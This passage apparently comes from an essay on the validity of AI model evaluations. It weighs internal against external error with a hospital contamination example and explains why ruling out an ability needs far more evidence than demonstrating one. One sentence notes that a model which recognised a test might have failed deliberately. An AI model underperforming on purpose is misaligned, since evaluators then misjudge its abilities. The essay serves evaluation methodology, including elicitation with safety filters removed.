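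| Test | Score | Internal error | External error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, first hospital's notes | 88% | 0 | +17.5 | +17.5 |
| Contaminated, own notes | 73.5% | +3 | 0 | +3 |

The test with the larger internal error gives the better answer. The hospital could work this out without knowing the model's true accuracy, provided it knew that at most a tenth of its sample had leaked. If the model got every leaked note right because of the leak, its true accuracy would be (73.5 − 10) / 0.9, or about 70.5%. If the leak made no difference, its true accuracy would be 73.5%. The hospital can't bound the error in the first test this way unless it knows how the two sets of notes differ. If it had no idea how many notes had leaked, it couldn't bound the error in the contaminated test either.

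The two errors can also cancel. If a faulty grader had lowered the first test's score by 17 points, to 71%, that score would have been almost exactly right for the second hospital. But nobody could have relied on this, so a small total error is a reason to trust a test only if the evaluator has grounds for expecting it.

Westreich and colleagues regard the two errors as symmetrical. Random assignment protects against internal error, and random sampling protects against external error. Researchers can sometimes correct either error by calculation, for example by using standardisation to correct external error.

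Researchers do not treat errors of internal and external validity equally. Westreich and colleagues reviewed the randomised trials that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2016. Only 21% discussed external validity when describing their results, and none of those adjusted the results to a target population.

However, Westreich and colleagues concede that internal error may matter more in practice, especially if it more often makes a harmful treatment look helpful. They call for evidence on this but offer none. Rothwell's comparison from the European carotid trial shows how large internal error can be, but one contrived case can't show which error is usually larger.

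### Showing an ability and ruling one out

Internal validity matters most when the conclusion is only that a model *can* do something. One correct proof is enough to show that a model can prove a particular theorem, without a representative sample of theorems. To establish internal validity, the evaluator has to check that the model did not copy the proof from its training data, that no person supplied the key step, and that the success was not a guess. Guessing is often easy to exclude. For example, the chance of answering all ten four-option questions correctly by guessing at random is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The demonstration does not show how often the model would succeed or what else it could prove.

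Showing that a model *cannot* do something takes far more evidence than showing that it can. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task, the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate is still about 3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). A model with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

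These figures also apply only to the prompt, tools and time limit that the evaluator used. Someone else might find a better prompt, and a model that recognised the test might have failed deliberately. To conclude that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator has to generalise to every way people might use the model, which is mostly a question of external validity.

Bernstein and colleagues describe one situation in which a negative result does generalise. If a social programme achieved nothing at randomly chosen centres that followed its guidelines exactly and served typical clients, it would probably achieve nothing under worse conditions either. They call these requirements highly restrictive.

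Evaluators can apply the same reasoning to a dangerous ability by removing a model's safety filters and giving it good tools and many attempts. If it fails, an ordinary user with fewer advantages will probably fail too. The reasoning is weaker here than for a social programme because no guidelines exist for getting the most out of a model, and users may discover better methods after the test. The laboratory trial met only part of this standard because its participants were novices.

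### Which version of the claim survives

Internal validity must logically come first for conclusions about causes, almost by definition, because a causal finding has to exist before anyone can extend it to new settings. It need not come first for predicting a model's score, because a shortcut the model relies on can keep working in new settings. Nor must it come first for minimizing total error, because a slightly flawed test on the target population can have less total error than a flawless test on a different population.

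Checking internal validity first is a sensible default when evaluators want to know why a model scored well or what it can do. Some internal checks take very little effort, such as running an agent that does nothing or a classifier that isn't given the questions, and they may make an expensive test at several new sites unnecessary. They also make later results easier to interpret. If a model's score falls at a second hospital, researchers who never checked the original score can't tell how much of that score was real.

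But the developer has to make one decision about external validity even earlier. Until the target population is defined, nobody can tell whether "FROM-ORG-A" is a shortcut or a useful clue. New data also often expose internal faults, so evaluators will usually have to move back and forth between the two kinds of check.

The advice about repairs is sound for developers. Elangovan and colleagues argue that internal factors are "far more controllable than external ones", and a developer can indeed delete signatures or remove leaked test items but cannot stop a hospital's patients from changing. A hospital that has bought a finished model cannot change it, but can test it on a sample of the hospital's own notes. The hospital should start with that test and, if the score is good enough, use matched pairs to find out which changes could lower the score.
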